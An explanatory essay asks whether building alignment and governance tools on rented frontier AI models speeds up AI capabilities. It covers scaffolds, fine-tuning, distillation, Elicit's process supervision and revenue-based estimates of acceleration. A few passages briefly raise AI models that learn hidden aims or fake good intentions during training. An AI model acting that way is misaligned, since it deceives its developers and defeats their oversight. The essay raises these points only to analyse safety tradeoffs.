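# Does building tools on frontier AI models advance AI capabilities?

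## What "advancing capabilities" can mean

AI companies and independent organisations use the most capable AI models to build tools for AI alignment and AI governance. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Governance covers the laws, agreements and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Some of these builders, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are laboratories, meaning that they train the models themselves. Others pay to use a laboratory's model without modifying it. Most builders want to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but critics argue that building useful tools on powerful models may speed up the development of even more powerful ones.

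Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and "how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". The definition in the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), did not include "in specific conditions". The addition matters because a model can do more in some conditions than in others, so a person can improve the conditions without changing the model. Whether that counts as advancing capabilities depends on the meaning of the phrase, which people use in at least four ways.

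### How a model reaches its users

A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units with connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

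Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text and other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

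After training, a model's weights stay fixed until somebody trains it again. Answering questions doesn't change them, so the model learns nothing from those questions unless the developer uses records of them in a new round of training.

Laboratories usually keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. An application is software that sends requests to an existing model and uses the answers, without changing the model's weights. For example, Elicit sells a literature-search tool, which finds and summarises research papers on a question. The tool sends the laboratory a prompt, which contains instructions, the user's question and perhaps the text of a paper. The model generates a reply on the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory sends it back and charges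 for the request.

The bill depends on the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed its Claude Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, and estimated that a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens. Sending the model one paper therefore costs about 50 cents. A search in which the model reads twenty papers and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each costs $10.40, nearly all of it for input.

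Application developers thus pay the lab and also send it data, but their contract determines how the lab may use that data. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that since March 2023 it has not trained its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

The scaffold is the code between the user and the model that gives the model tools, memory, sub-tasks and repeated attempts. In the literature-search tool, the scaffold might ask the model to turn the user's question into search terms, run those terms through a database of papers, and send the abstracts back for the model to rank. It would then fetch the full text of the best twenty papers and ask the model for notes on each. Finally, it would send each note back with the passage it came from, ask the model whether the passage supports the note, and discard the notes that fail. The model does the language work at each step, but it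 would not have carried out this sequence by itself from a single question in a chat window.

The scaffold is also called the harness. Anthropic uses the two words as synonyms for the system that lets a model act as an agent, using tools to pursue a task over many steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the prompt and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that keeps calling the model, but this distinction doesn't affect the dispute.

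The difference between a scaffold and a change to the weights matters because it affects who benefits. If the builders of the search tool improve their scaffold, their own users benefit, but the model behaves as before for every other customer. When the laboratory improves the weights, every application on that model can improve without any work by its builders.

Two practices make this distinction less clear. The first is fine-tuning. OpenAI's documentation includes an API route for fine-tuning jobs, and a customer who uses it does more than build an application, because it changes the weights in a version of the model for its own use. The second is using harnesses in training. Hugging Face explains that developers can run many of the same loops in parallel during training and use the results to update the model. Code that began as a scaffold around a finished model can then become part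 of the process that makes the next one.

### Four things the phrase can mean

Trained ability is what a model can do because of its weights. Trained ability has increased when a new model solves problems the old one could not, with the same prompt and tools. This is probably what most people think of when they hear that capabilities have advanced.

Elicited ability is what users get a given model to do with prompts and a scaffold. It can rise for years after training has stopped. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts improvements made after the initial training into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. This list doesn't exactly match elicited ability, because it includes cheap fine-tuning (to make a model better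 at using a web browser, for instance), which changes the weights.

It is also hard to tell trained ability from elicited ability in a working system. Suppose the search tool answers a question that the bare model gets wrong. The model may have had the ability all along and the scaffold brought it out, or the ability may belong only to the combination, since the model has no internal database of papers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats distinguishing these cases as an open problem.

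An overhang is the gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got them to do. When the overhang is large, someone with a clever scaffold can make AI do much more in practice without any new model. The size of the overhang is hard to know in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which treats any one-time attempt to draw out a frontier model's full ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

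Pace means how soon more capable models arrive, whereas trained and elicited ability describe what a system does at a given moment. If an activity brings a model of a given ability forward from March 2029 to January 2029, it has raised the pace by two months. An application could raise the pace because the fees it pays the laboratory help fund the next training run, because its success attracts investors to the industry, or because it helps the people who build models work faster. The extreme case of this last effect is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. An application can also slow the pace by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, weighs this effect against the hype and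 investment an application generates.

Spread is how widely people use abilities that already exist. When a hospital or a ministry starts using a model that has been on sale for a year, spread increases but the frontier does not move. Spread can also increase through training. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This raises the student's trained ability, sometimes by a lot and for little money. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, distillation needs a stronger model to start from, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art.

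### The same tool, used in different ways

A tool can advance capabilities in one of these senses and have almost no effect in the others. If a charity builds a literature-search tool on a rented model for its own five researchers, and the checking step works well, they will get reliable summaries where the plain chat window gave them invented references. The tool will have raised elicited ability, but the weights will be the same, five people will make no visible difference to spread, and a few hundred dollars a month in fees will be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

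Suppose the charity then stops improving the tool and gives it to 40,000 students. The tool can do exactly what it could before, so neither trained nor elicited ability has changed. But spread has increased, and the fees are no longer trivial. At $10.40 a search, one search per student per week comes to more than $400,000 a week. Money on that scale might affect pace by bringing the next model forward, but whether it does, and by how much, can't be determined from the tool's performance.

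A laboratory might instead train its next model on records of successful searches, so that the model plans searches well without a scaffold. That is a gain in trained ability, and it exists before any customer has access to the model. Or the laboratory might leave its models unchanged and give the search tool to the engineers who design its training runs. If the tool helps them find a useful method in an old paper a month earlier than they otherwise would have, the pace of AI progress has increased, even though the students have the same tool.

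A builder and a critic can honestly disagree about whether the same piece of software advances capabilities, because the builder is thinking about whether it changes the model's weights and the critic about whether it brings forward the next model's release.

### Laboratories and renters

A laboratory that builds tools on its own model has the weights, the training code and often a stronger, unreleased model. It might build a team of AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments (automated alignment research). It might also build a governance tool, such as a monitoring system that shows staff how customers use its models without exposing private conversations.

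An outside organisation can build tools using its account with the laboratory and the code its own programmers write. For alignment, it might build a program that uses the laboratory's model to check transcripts of another model's behaviour for signs of deception. For governance, it might build a negotiation assistant that searches for terms several governments could all accept. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists automated negotiation, treaty verification and forecasting among the applications worth speeding up.

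Laboratories and outside organisations can build similar tools, but a laboratory's tools can feed into the next model more directly. A laboratory that discovers a better way to make agents do research can use the discovery in its own training. An outside organisation cannot access the model's weights. Its influence on them depends on what it pays the laboratory, what data it agrees to share, and whether the laboratory copies the organisation's published methods.

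### Why people care about speed

Some people find the question urgent because they think safety work needs time. That work includes research into how to control and understand AI systems, and even slower tasks such as writing laws and training inspectors. Bengio and colleagues note that rapid development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. To illustrate the worry with invented numbers, suppose that making a very capable model safe will take ten more years of research, and that such a model will arrive in eight. The research would finish two years after the model arrived, and a tool that brought the model forward by one year would widen that gap to three.

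But if the same tool also cuts the research from ten years to eight, the shortfall drops to one year, so the tool has helped even though it raised the pace. This is differential progress, which means speeding up protective work more than the work that creates the danger. Forethought emphasises the order in which abilities arrive, because in a period of fast progress even a small boost to a protective ability could mean that it arrives before the dangerous ability it is supposed to counter. In this example, the model's arrival a year earlier is a capability externality, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work. People who favour differential progress still count that as a drawback and ask whether the protection was worth it.

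Any such sum must also account for the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If a commercial firm would have released the same search tool three months later, the charity is responsible only for three months of earlier access and whatever followed from that. Forethought guesses that the speed-up may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for neglected ones. If that is right, a safety organisation has the most influence, good or bad, over the applications that firms are least interested in building.

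Other people, some of whom call themselves accelerationists, see faster progress as good in itself rather than as a problem. They expect powerful AI to bring new medicines and greater wealth, and argue that people will die or stay poor if it is delayed. On this view, an alignment tool that also brings better models sooner has two benefits. Forethought does treat an earlier arrival of advanced AI as a possible downside, but also accepts that holding back a powerful technology often has real downsides.

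A person can favor advancing capabilities in some of these four senses and oppose it in others. For example, someone can support the widest possible use of today's models, and even the most sophisticated scaffolds around them, but still want the next generation of models to come later.

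## The view that an unchanged model means no advance

A builder can answer the critics by arguing that AI capabilities advance only when models get better. An application sends requests to a model without changing it, so on this view, building one does not advance AI capabilities.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. For the simplest applications, such as a search tool built on a rented model, it is also hard to dispute that the model stays the same.

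The claim that only better models count as progress needs more defence, since a user who gets twice as much done with a good tool might well call that progress. One defence is that a better model can improve every application built on it, including some the laboratory never thought of and might not like, while a scaffold that checks summaries against their sources mostly helps with summaries. Someone worried about engineered viruses or automated hacking therefore has good reason to watch for the next model and very little reason to watch a literature-search tool.

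Another defence is that the danger comes from training. Many people who fear advanced AI fear a model that has learned to pursue its own aims and hide them from its developers. Training might produce such a model by accident, because nobody writes the weights by hand and nobody can easily read them. Programmers do write scaffolds by hand, and their colleagues can read every step. On this view, there is a reason to be suspicious of abilities that come from training that doesn't apply to abilities built around an existing model.

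The builder claims that the laboratory made the progress when it trained the model, and that the application only uses that progress. The builder can make this claim even if the tool saves its users thousands of hours.

### What Ought and Elicit claimed

Ought, a non-profit AI laboratory, doesn't argue for this view in its public statements, though it seems likely to hold it, since it built the research assistant Elicit to try to reduce the risks from advanced AI.

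Elicit splits a hard question into easy ones. In an August 2022 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought gave the example of a user who wants to know whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. Elicit might check separately whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. For the participants, it might check whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, then whether a given paragraph states that there was one. That last question is a simple task on a short text, and the model can return a confidence level with the relevant passage. Ought calls this supervising the process, because people can check each step of the reasoning. The alternative is to train a whole system on whether its final answers get good ratings.

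Ought's reason for preferring this design resembles the defence about where danger comes from. A system trained as a whole on people's ratings gets the same reward whether it has the right intentions or is faking them during training. Ought argued that a system made of small parts, each with a task people understand, leaves less room for hidden intentions. It concluded that Elicit was a safer way to build capable AI, which is different from concluding that Elicit didn't make AI more capable. Ought's stated mission was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning. One participant said that AI that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems is exactly what people are afraid of. Ought replied that the thing to fear is sophisticated planning that nobody knows how to direct towards good ends.

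The same participant later asked whether Ought thought it wasn't advancing abilities relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The participant was guessing at why Ought considered Elicit safe. Ought's answer, which began with "No", corrected that guess by saying that its case for alignment did not depend on Elicit only giving advice. Ought didn't say whether Elicit advanced those abilities, so the "No" was not an admission that it did.

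Another participant asked whether Ought believed that Elicit would not meaningfully speed up AGI research, perhaps because Ought would treat such research as misuse. No reply appears in the session. Elsewhere in it, Ought said that it could monitor and restrict usage to prevent misuse, but it did not mention restricting AI research.

Ought answered the worry in the comments under *Ought's theory of change* (2022), a post on how it expected Elicit to do good. It accepted that Elicit might make "a non-zero contribution to ML [machine learning] capabilities", but still expected Elicit to reduce the risk of catastrophe by improving people's thinking about such risks and moving the field towards systems that are easier to align. It added that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI research a lot, it would also be very useful for safety research.

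That argument is about the balance of effects, so it makes sense only from somebody who thinks that an application has some effect on capabilities. It is also incomplete, because two effects can grow together while one stays ten times the size of the other. In the August session, Ought reported about 10,000 monthly users, who said that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week. The effect on AI research depends on how many of them were doing AI research, and Ought gave no figure. It did promise to focus on supporting safety researchers, and admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well.

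On its page *Elicit and AI Safety*, Elicit claims that it improves people's reasoning about important decisions and that it pioneers process supervision. In a 2025 copy, Elicit opened by calling these its "two main impacts" on AI safety. By 2026, it had dropped that sentence and kept the rest. Elicit doesn't mention any effect on capabilities in either version, so it would be wrong to cite the page as a claim that Elicit doesn't advance them.

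A deeper problem with applying the unchanged-model argument to Ought and Elicit is that both hoped to change how other people build AI. Elicit wants to demonstrate its methods to the laboratories that train large models, among others, and Ought told the August session that it wanted others to adopt its approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". A laboratory that adopts a method out of self-interest presumably does so because the method works well. If the plan succeeds, the application will have influenced later models, and some of that influence may make them more capable. An organisation that cites this influence as a benefit of its work must also take into account any harm it causes.

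In a 2025 forum thread, *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, an outside commenter called habryka did not feel that Elicit was "accelerating timelines very much", meaning bringing powerful AI much closer, and found it unclear whether Elicit was good or bad for the world overall. This is one informed person's impression, with no figures behind it, and it is again compatible with some acceleration.

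The startups habryka did consider harmful are those that bet on creating very powerful AGI and those that accelerate AI-driven research and development. A company of the second kind could do all its work on a rented model without changing its weights. So habryka was judging applications by what people use them for, and the unchanged-model argument gives no reason to do that.

Another commenter in the thread came closer to the argument by listing a category of companies that apply AI to a specific problem "without generally increasing capabilities". But the examples include Midjourney, which trains its own image models, so the commenter seems to be distinguishing narrow abilities from general ones. The commenter labeled even these companies only "neutral / debatable".

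### Similar lines in policy and law

Policymakers also distinguish making models from using them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not define pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a definition in a report later that year. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research. Some could move to running existing models for customers and developing new applications, and the rest to research that makes further automation safer or helps society withstand the effects of new AI abilities.

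On this definition, a laboratory can work on new applications as one alternative to pushing the frontier in a dangerous way. This supports builders, and the reasoning is sound up to a point, since a chip running a model for a hospital can't train the next model at the same time.

IFP's proposal concerns how a laboratory divides resources it already has, so it doesn't show that applications have no effect on the frontier. An outside company that builds a popular application doesn't automatically take chips away from training, and the fees it pays might buy more of them. The automated AI research that IFP wants to slow is also a use of existing models, which write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. Both habryka and IFP therefore treat one kind of application as a possible danger, whether or not its builders change the model's weights. Even with pacing, IFP expects that research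 could improve AI much faster than it does today.

The European Union's AI Act separates models from products more sharply. It places one set of duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model and another on the provider of an AI system, which is a product with a model inside it. The model's provider has to document how it trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and it has further duties if the model is among the most capable. A company that rents the model and builds a product on it is normally the provider of the system only. The European Commission explains that an AI agent will also typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

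A company that modifies a model can become a model provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If a laboratory used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, a company would become a provider if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it.

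Laboratories often keep their training compute secret, so there is a fallback threshold for companies that can't find out or estimate the figure. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model in the most capable class, and a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them.

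The law's purpose is to decide who owes which duties, so it doesn't settle whether applications advance capabilities. One of its exceptions shows this. Suppose an American laboratory clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a customer builds a product on the model and sells it there anyway. The Commission would treat the customer as the model's provider, even though the customer never changed the weights, because someone has to be responsible for the model in the EU and the customer brought it there.

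Courts can also hold the builder of an application responsible for what a model does inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that parts of the app had drawn out the behaviour. If builders can deserve blame for what they draw out of an unchanged model, they can presumably also deserve credit, or criticism, for drawing out useful abilities.

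Sun and colleagues also found the boundary between model and system unclear. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, which together contained about twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the arrangement of the network), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This fits the unchanged-model argument well because it makes the whole scaffold part of the system rather than the model.

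### Fine-tuning, copying and feedback

Fine-tuning is the simplest case to classify because it gives the customer a model with new weights, so the claim that the model is unchanged is false. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify a model can create risks by improving its capabilities or weakening its safety features. A modification too small to make a company a model provider under the EU's threshold can still make the model better at something.

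A defender might reply that fine-tuning for a narrow purpose doesn't advance the frontier. If a charity fine-tunes a model to pick out sample sizes from medical papers, other customers still get the ordinary version, and the best general-purpose model is no better than before. That seems right, but it changes the test from whether anyone changed the weights to whether anyone raised the highest level of general ability. An organisation that fine-tunes can still make a reasonable case under the new test, but it has to say how much the model improved and at what.

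Fine-tuning through an API also makes it unclear who modified the model. The customer chooses the examples and pays for the work, while the laboratory runs the training and keeps the weights on its own computers. The Commission says such cases need individual assessment, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

Training another model on the outputs creates a different problem for the argument. Suppose an alignment group has a frontier model grade 100,000 transcripts for signs of deception, then trains a small model to give the same grades. Under the argument as first stated, there is no advance, because the frontier model hasn't changed. But the small model can now do something it couldn't before. To handle this case correctly, the defender has to make the argument depend on every model staying unchanged, which isn't true here.

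The harm may still be slight, since distillation can't directly advance the frontier and a small model that only grades transcripts is unlikely to threaten anyone. Copying matters more when a rival does it on a large scale. IFP recommends that US agencies help companies counter "adversarial distillation" of American models, and lists this among the ways to extend the American lead in AI. On that view, copying can help competitors catch up even if the leader's model doesn't change.

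Feedback to the developer is the hardest case, because the change comes later. When Elicit's users gave an answer a thumbs-down in 2022, the feedback went to Ought, which could use it to improve Elicit. But an organisation can also send what it learns to the laboratory whose model it rents. Suppose an outside group finds that a model invents a reference in one summary out of fifty, and sends the laboratory 2,000 examples. The model's weights don't change at first, but six months later the laboratory uses the examples to train a new model, which invents far fewer references. The new model is safer, because people can trust it more, and more capable, because it does research better.

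The application did not change the current model, but it helped to improve the next one. Whether this can happen without anyone deliberately sending feedback depends partly on the laboratory's data terms. The builder's argument holds only if the application also contributes nothing to later models. The fact that the weights are fixed today can't establish this, because an application could contribute through money, data or influence.

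### Whether only trained ability counts

An organisation can avoid all three difficulties by renting a model, never fine-tuning it, training nothing on its outputs and sending nothing back. Its application then leaves trained ability unchanged. The conclusion that it hasn't advanced capabilities still depends on the premise that only trained ability counts.

The defences of that premise show that a gain in trained ability is usually more worrying than a gain in elicited ability, since a new model has wider effects than a new scaffold and training can hide things that readable code can't. But the argument works only if gains in elicited ability count for nothing, and that is hardest to accept when the application is powerful. If a scaffold lets an existing model carry out a cyberattack that it couldn't manage from a chat window, the unchanged weights do nothing to reduce the harm to the victim.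 People also can't always see what a scaffold will do. They can read the code that joins the steps together, but the model still produces each step, and a long chain of steps may lead to a result that none of the programmers expected.

A builder can also defend the premise by defining "capabilities" as trained ability, which is fine if the builder says so. The conclusion is then true of every application that leaves the weights unchanged, including one that designs better training runs for a laboratory, so it can't reassure a critic who worries about the pace of AI progress.

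## The view that using the models speeds up their successors

Critics who worry about the pace of AI progress argue that an application can speed up the next model without changing the current one, because it brings in money for the developer. Customers pay for every request, and rising revenue and visible demand persuade investors to put in more capital. The developer spends the money on computing power and staff, and finishes its next model sooner. On this view, an alignment tool speeds up the next model as much as an advertising tool with the same monthly bill.

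A participant in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* reported hearing that "any AI startup is bad because it increases AI investment and therefore reduces timelines", but didn't name anyone who believes this and wanted the claim clarified. habryka doubted that Elicit was speeding up AI very much, but thought that companies making art and music with AI "might drive investment into the AI sector", which could make them harmful on balance. Even so, habryka thought that working on them could be good for the world. Another commenter believed that every company building general-purpose frontier models had done more harm than good, but exempted narrow AI companies with "~zero chance of accelerating AGI". Some narrow companies pay a frontier developer to use its model, so the exemption applies to them only if those fees do almost nothing to speed up AGI.

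### Revenue, investors and computing power

The developers' revenue is large and has grown quickly. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to an anonymous source in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was about $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That figure is more reliable because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. However, Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

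Companies also quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. An unconfirmed report in September put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. OpenAI later gave a figure of $50 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the difference to accounting. The run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October.

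Businesses provide most of this money. In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* put their share of Anthropic's revenue at more than 80%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from corporate clients too. But neither figure separates companies that build applications on the models from other business customers, such as a bank that buys a coding assistant for its own programmers. The application builders' share could be much smaller.

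Investors care about revenue. After a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed in October that it expected a revenue gap of around $20 billion, and NDTV Profit reported that the company had reduced its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. This fits the critics' argument, but the Nasdaq share index had also fallen more than 11% since early October, so investors may have become warier of the whole industry.

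Better models also bring in revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stalled growth to a model that customers didn't much like. Revenue and ability would therefore rise together even if customers' money had no effect on progress, so a chart of the two can't show how much the money matters.

There is better evidence on how the money is spent. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed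 to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which is most of a year's revenue at the October rate. Anthropic could not keep up such payments for long without its customers.

More computing power should bring the next model sooner if the developer wants it sooner. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its own successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September. When the shares began trading, he promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If he keeps that promise,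 safety work will sometimes determine the release date, and in those cases extra money will not bring it forward. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to slow down only a little unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Customers' data

Customers could also speed up development of the next model by providing examples for it to learn from, though OpenAI promises not to train on its API customers' data unless they opt in.

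Opting in could matter more than the fees. An alignment group may have thousands of transcripts in which experts correct a model's reasoning on difficult research tasks, and a developer can't easily buy those elsewhere. The promise covers only the API, so a researcher who pastes the same transcripts into a personal chat account has to check that account's terms. Even a developer that never trains on a customer's data can see from its billing records which uses are growing, then build a competing product or train its next model to do better at those uses.

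Business customers seem to care about whether their data is stored, as well as whether it is used for training. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for its slower third quarter.

### What $1 million a year would do

Suppose an organisation spends $1 million a year on OpenAI's models. At a run rate of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI's progress is proportional to its revenue, the organisation's spending brings that progress forward by 0.002% of a year, or about 10.5 minutes, each year.

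A critic could object that this leaves out investors, who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its run rate. If every dollar of fees attracted another $25 of spending on new models, the organisation's effect would be roughly 25 times as large, or about 4.4 hours a year. Other recent figures give similar results.

| Figures used | Run rate | Share of revenue | Time gained per year | Valuation | Time gained with the multiplier |
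|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier reports | $70 billion | 0.0014% | 7.5 minutes | $1.4 trillion | 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI, November | $50 billion | 0.0020% | 10.5 minutes | $1.25 trillion | 4.4 hours |
| Anthropic, October–November | $81 billion | 0.0012% | 6.5 minutes | $1.5 trillion | 2 hours |

The multiplier is hard to defend. A valuation is the price of the whole company, but the company receives cash only for the new shares it sells. Anthropic's share sale raised $107 billion, about 7% of its valuation. Even if each dollar of fees attracts $25 of capital, the same is true of every customer's dollar, so the developer's total funds grow by the same factor and the organisation's share of them is still 0.002%. The multiplier would raise that share only if the organisation attracted more investment per dollar than other customers do.

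Even the smaller figure depends on doubtful assumptions, including that the $1 million is money Anthropic would not otherwise receive. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that customers want more computing power than it has, so if one organisation cancelled its account, another customer might take up the capacity and pay for it. A critic can answer that unmet demand justifies the next order for chips. That seems right, but adding to unmet demand is a weaker kind of influence than paying for a training run.

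The calculation also assumes that more money means proportionally faster progress, but money may not be what limits the developers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, and OpenAI has told reporters that it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If the limit is the supply of chips, electricity or good ideas, another $1 million will make very little difference.

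Spending on AI also grows so fast that the developer would soon have had the extra money anyway. If spending on computing multiplies by *g* each year and a customer raises it by a fraction *f*, the developer reaches any given level of spending ln(1 + *f*) / ln(*g*) years earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, so *g* is about 3.84. If $1 million raises that spending by 0.0012%, the same percentage as for revenue, the gain is about five minutes. This is close to the 6.5 minutes in the table, but here the gain doesn't accumulate from year to year. A customer who pays for ten years brings the last model forward by about five minutes at most, and by less if its bill grows more slowly than the developer's spending.

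Finally, the calculation treats one developer's progress as the whole field's. If the developer is behind its rivals, helping it doesn't advance the frontier. If it is in the lead, its success might push the others to spend more, which would make the effect larger than in the table. The other corrections mostly make the effect smaller, so I would treat ten minutes as a high estimate of the fees' effect.

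### Whether the fees help the developer at all

Some defenders of applications go further and argue that AI companies sell their models below cost, so heavy use leaves them less money for training. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), but that loss includes the cost of research, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI sells its models below cost. A company can make money on every customer and still lose billions because it is training new models, which is the use of the money that critics object to.

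Anthropic's prospectus separates the two costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.29 billion, which left about 85 cents of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. PitchBook had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, and even at that margin, the average customer would have paid more than it cost to serve.

The argument may still hold for particular users. Someone on a fixed monthly subscription who runs the model day and night could cost the developer more than the subscription brings in, and a safety group with free credits brings in nothing. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the half-year. But unprofitable use can also attract investors, because they look at how fast demand is growing. OpenAI has raised money at a valuation of more than a trillion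 dollars despite its losses.

Defenders can also point out that serving customers ties up chips. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool shared by all its work, and the pool is too small to meet demand. The company doesn't disclose how it divides the pool, but giving more to customers leaves less for research unless it rents extra chips at short notice, usually at a higher price.

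The size of this effect can be estimated from the same accounts. For every $1 million in fees, customers used on average about $146,000 of computing power, and Anthropic had about $660,000 left after also paying its sales partners and marketing costs. The computing power customers used might have gone to research, but the money left over could buy about four and a half times as much.

Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so customers compete with research for capacity today, and their fees pay for more chips later. Heavy customer use might even slow AI progress for the next three months. Over several years the fees probably matter more, as long as Anthropic spends the surplus on computing and can find the chips to buy.

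### Small shares and approval

Critics ask who is responsible for the total if every customer's share is negligible. In June, more than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude. A thousand customers who each spent exactly $1 million a year with OpenAI would provide 2% of its revenue. If progress is proportional to revenue, together they would bring OpenAI's progress forward by about a week every year, or about ten minutes per customer.

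If all safety organisations adopt a common rule on whether to rent frontier models, they should consider their combined spending. But an organisation that decides alone changes only its own share. That share may still be significant if many people use its tools. The charity with 40,000 students using its search tool would spend about $21.6 million a year, equivalent to 3.8 hours of progress for each year of use.

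A few minutes can also be worth a lot. If a month's delay in the arrival of very powerful AI were worth $10 billion to the world (an invented number), 10.5 minutes would be worth about $2.4 million, more than the organisation paid. An accelerationist could use the same sum to count those minutes as a benefit. Either way, the organisation has to compare the effect with the good its tool does, and can't dismiss the effect just because it is measured in minutes.

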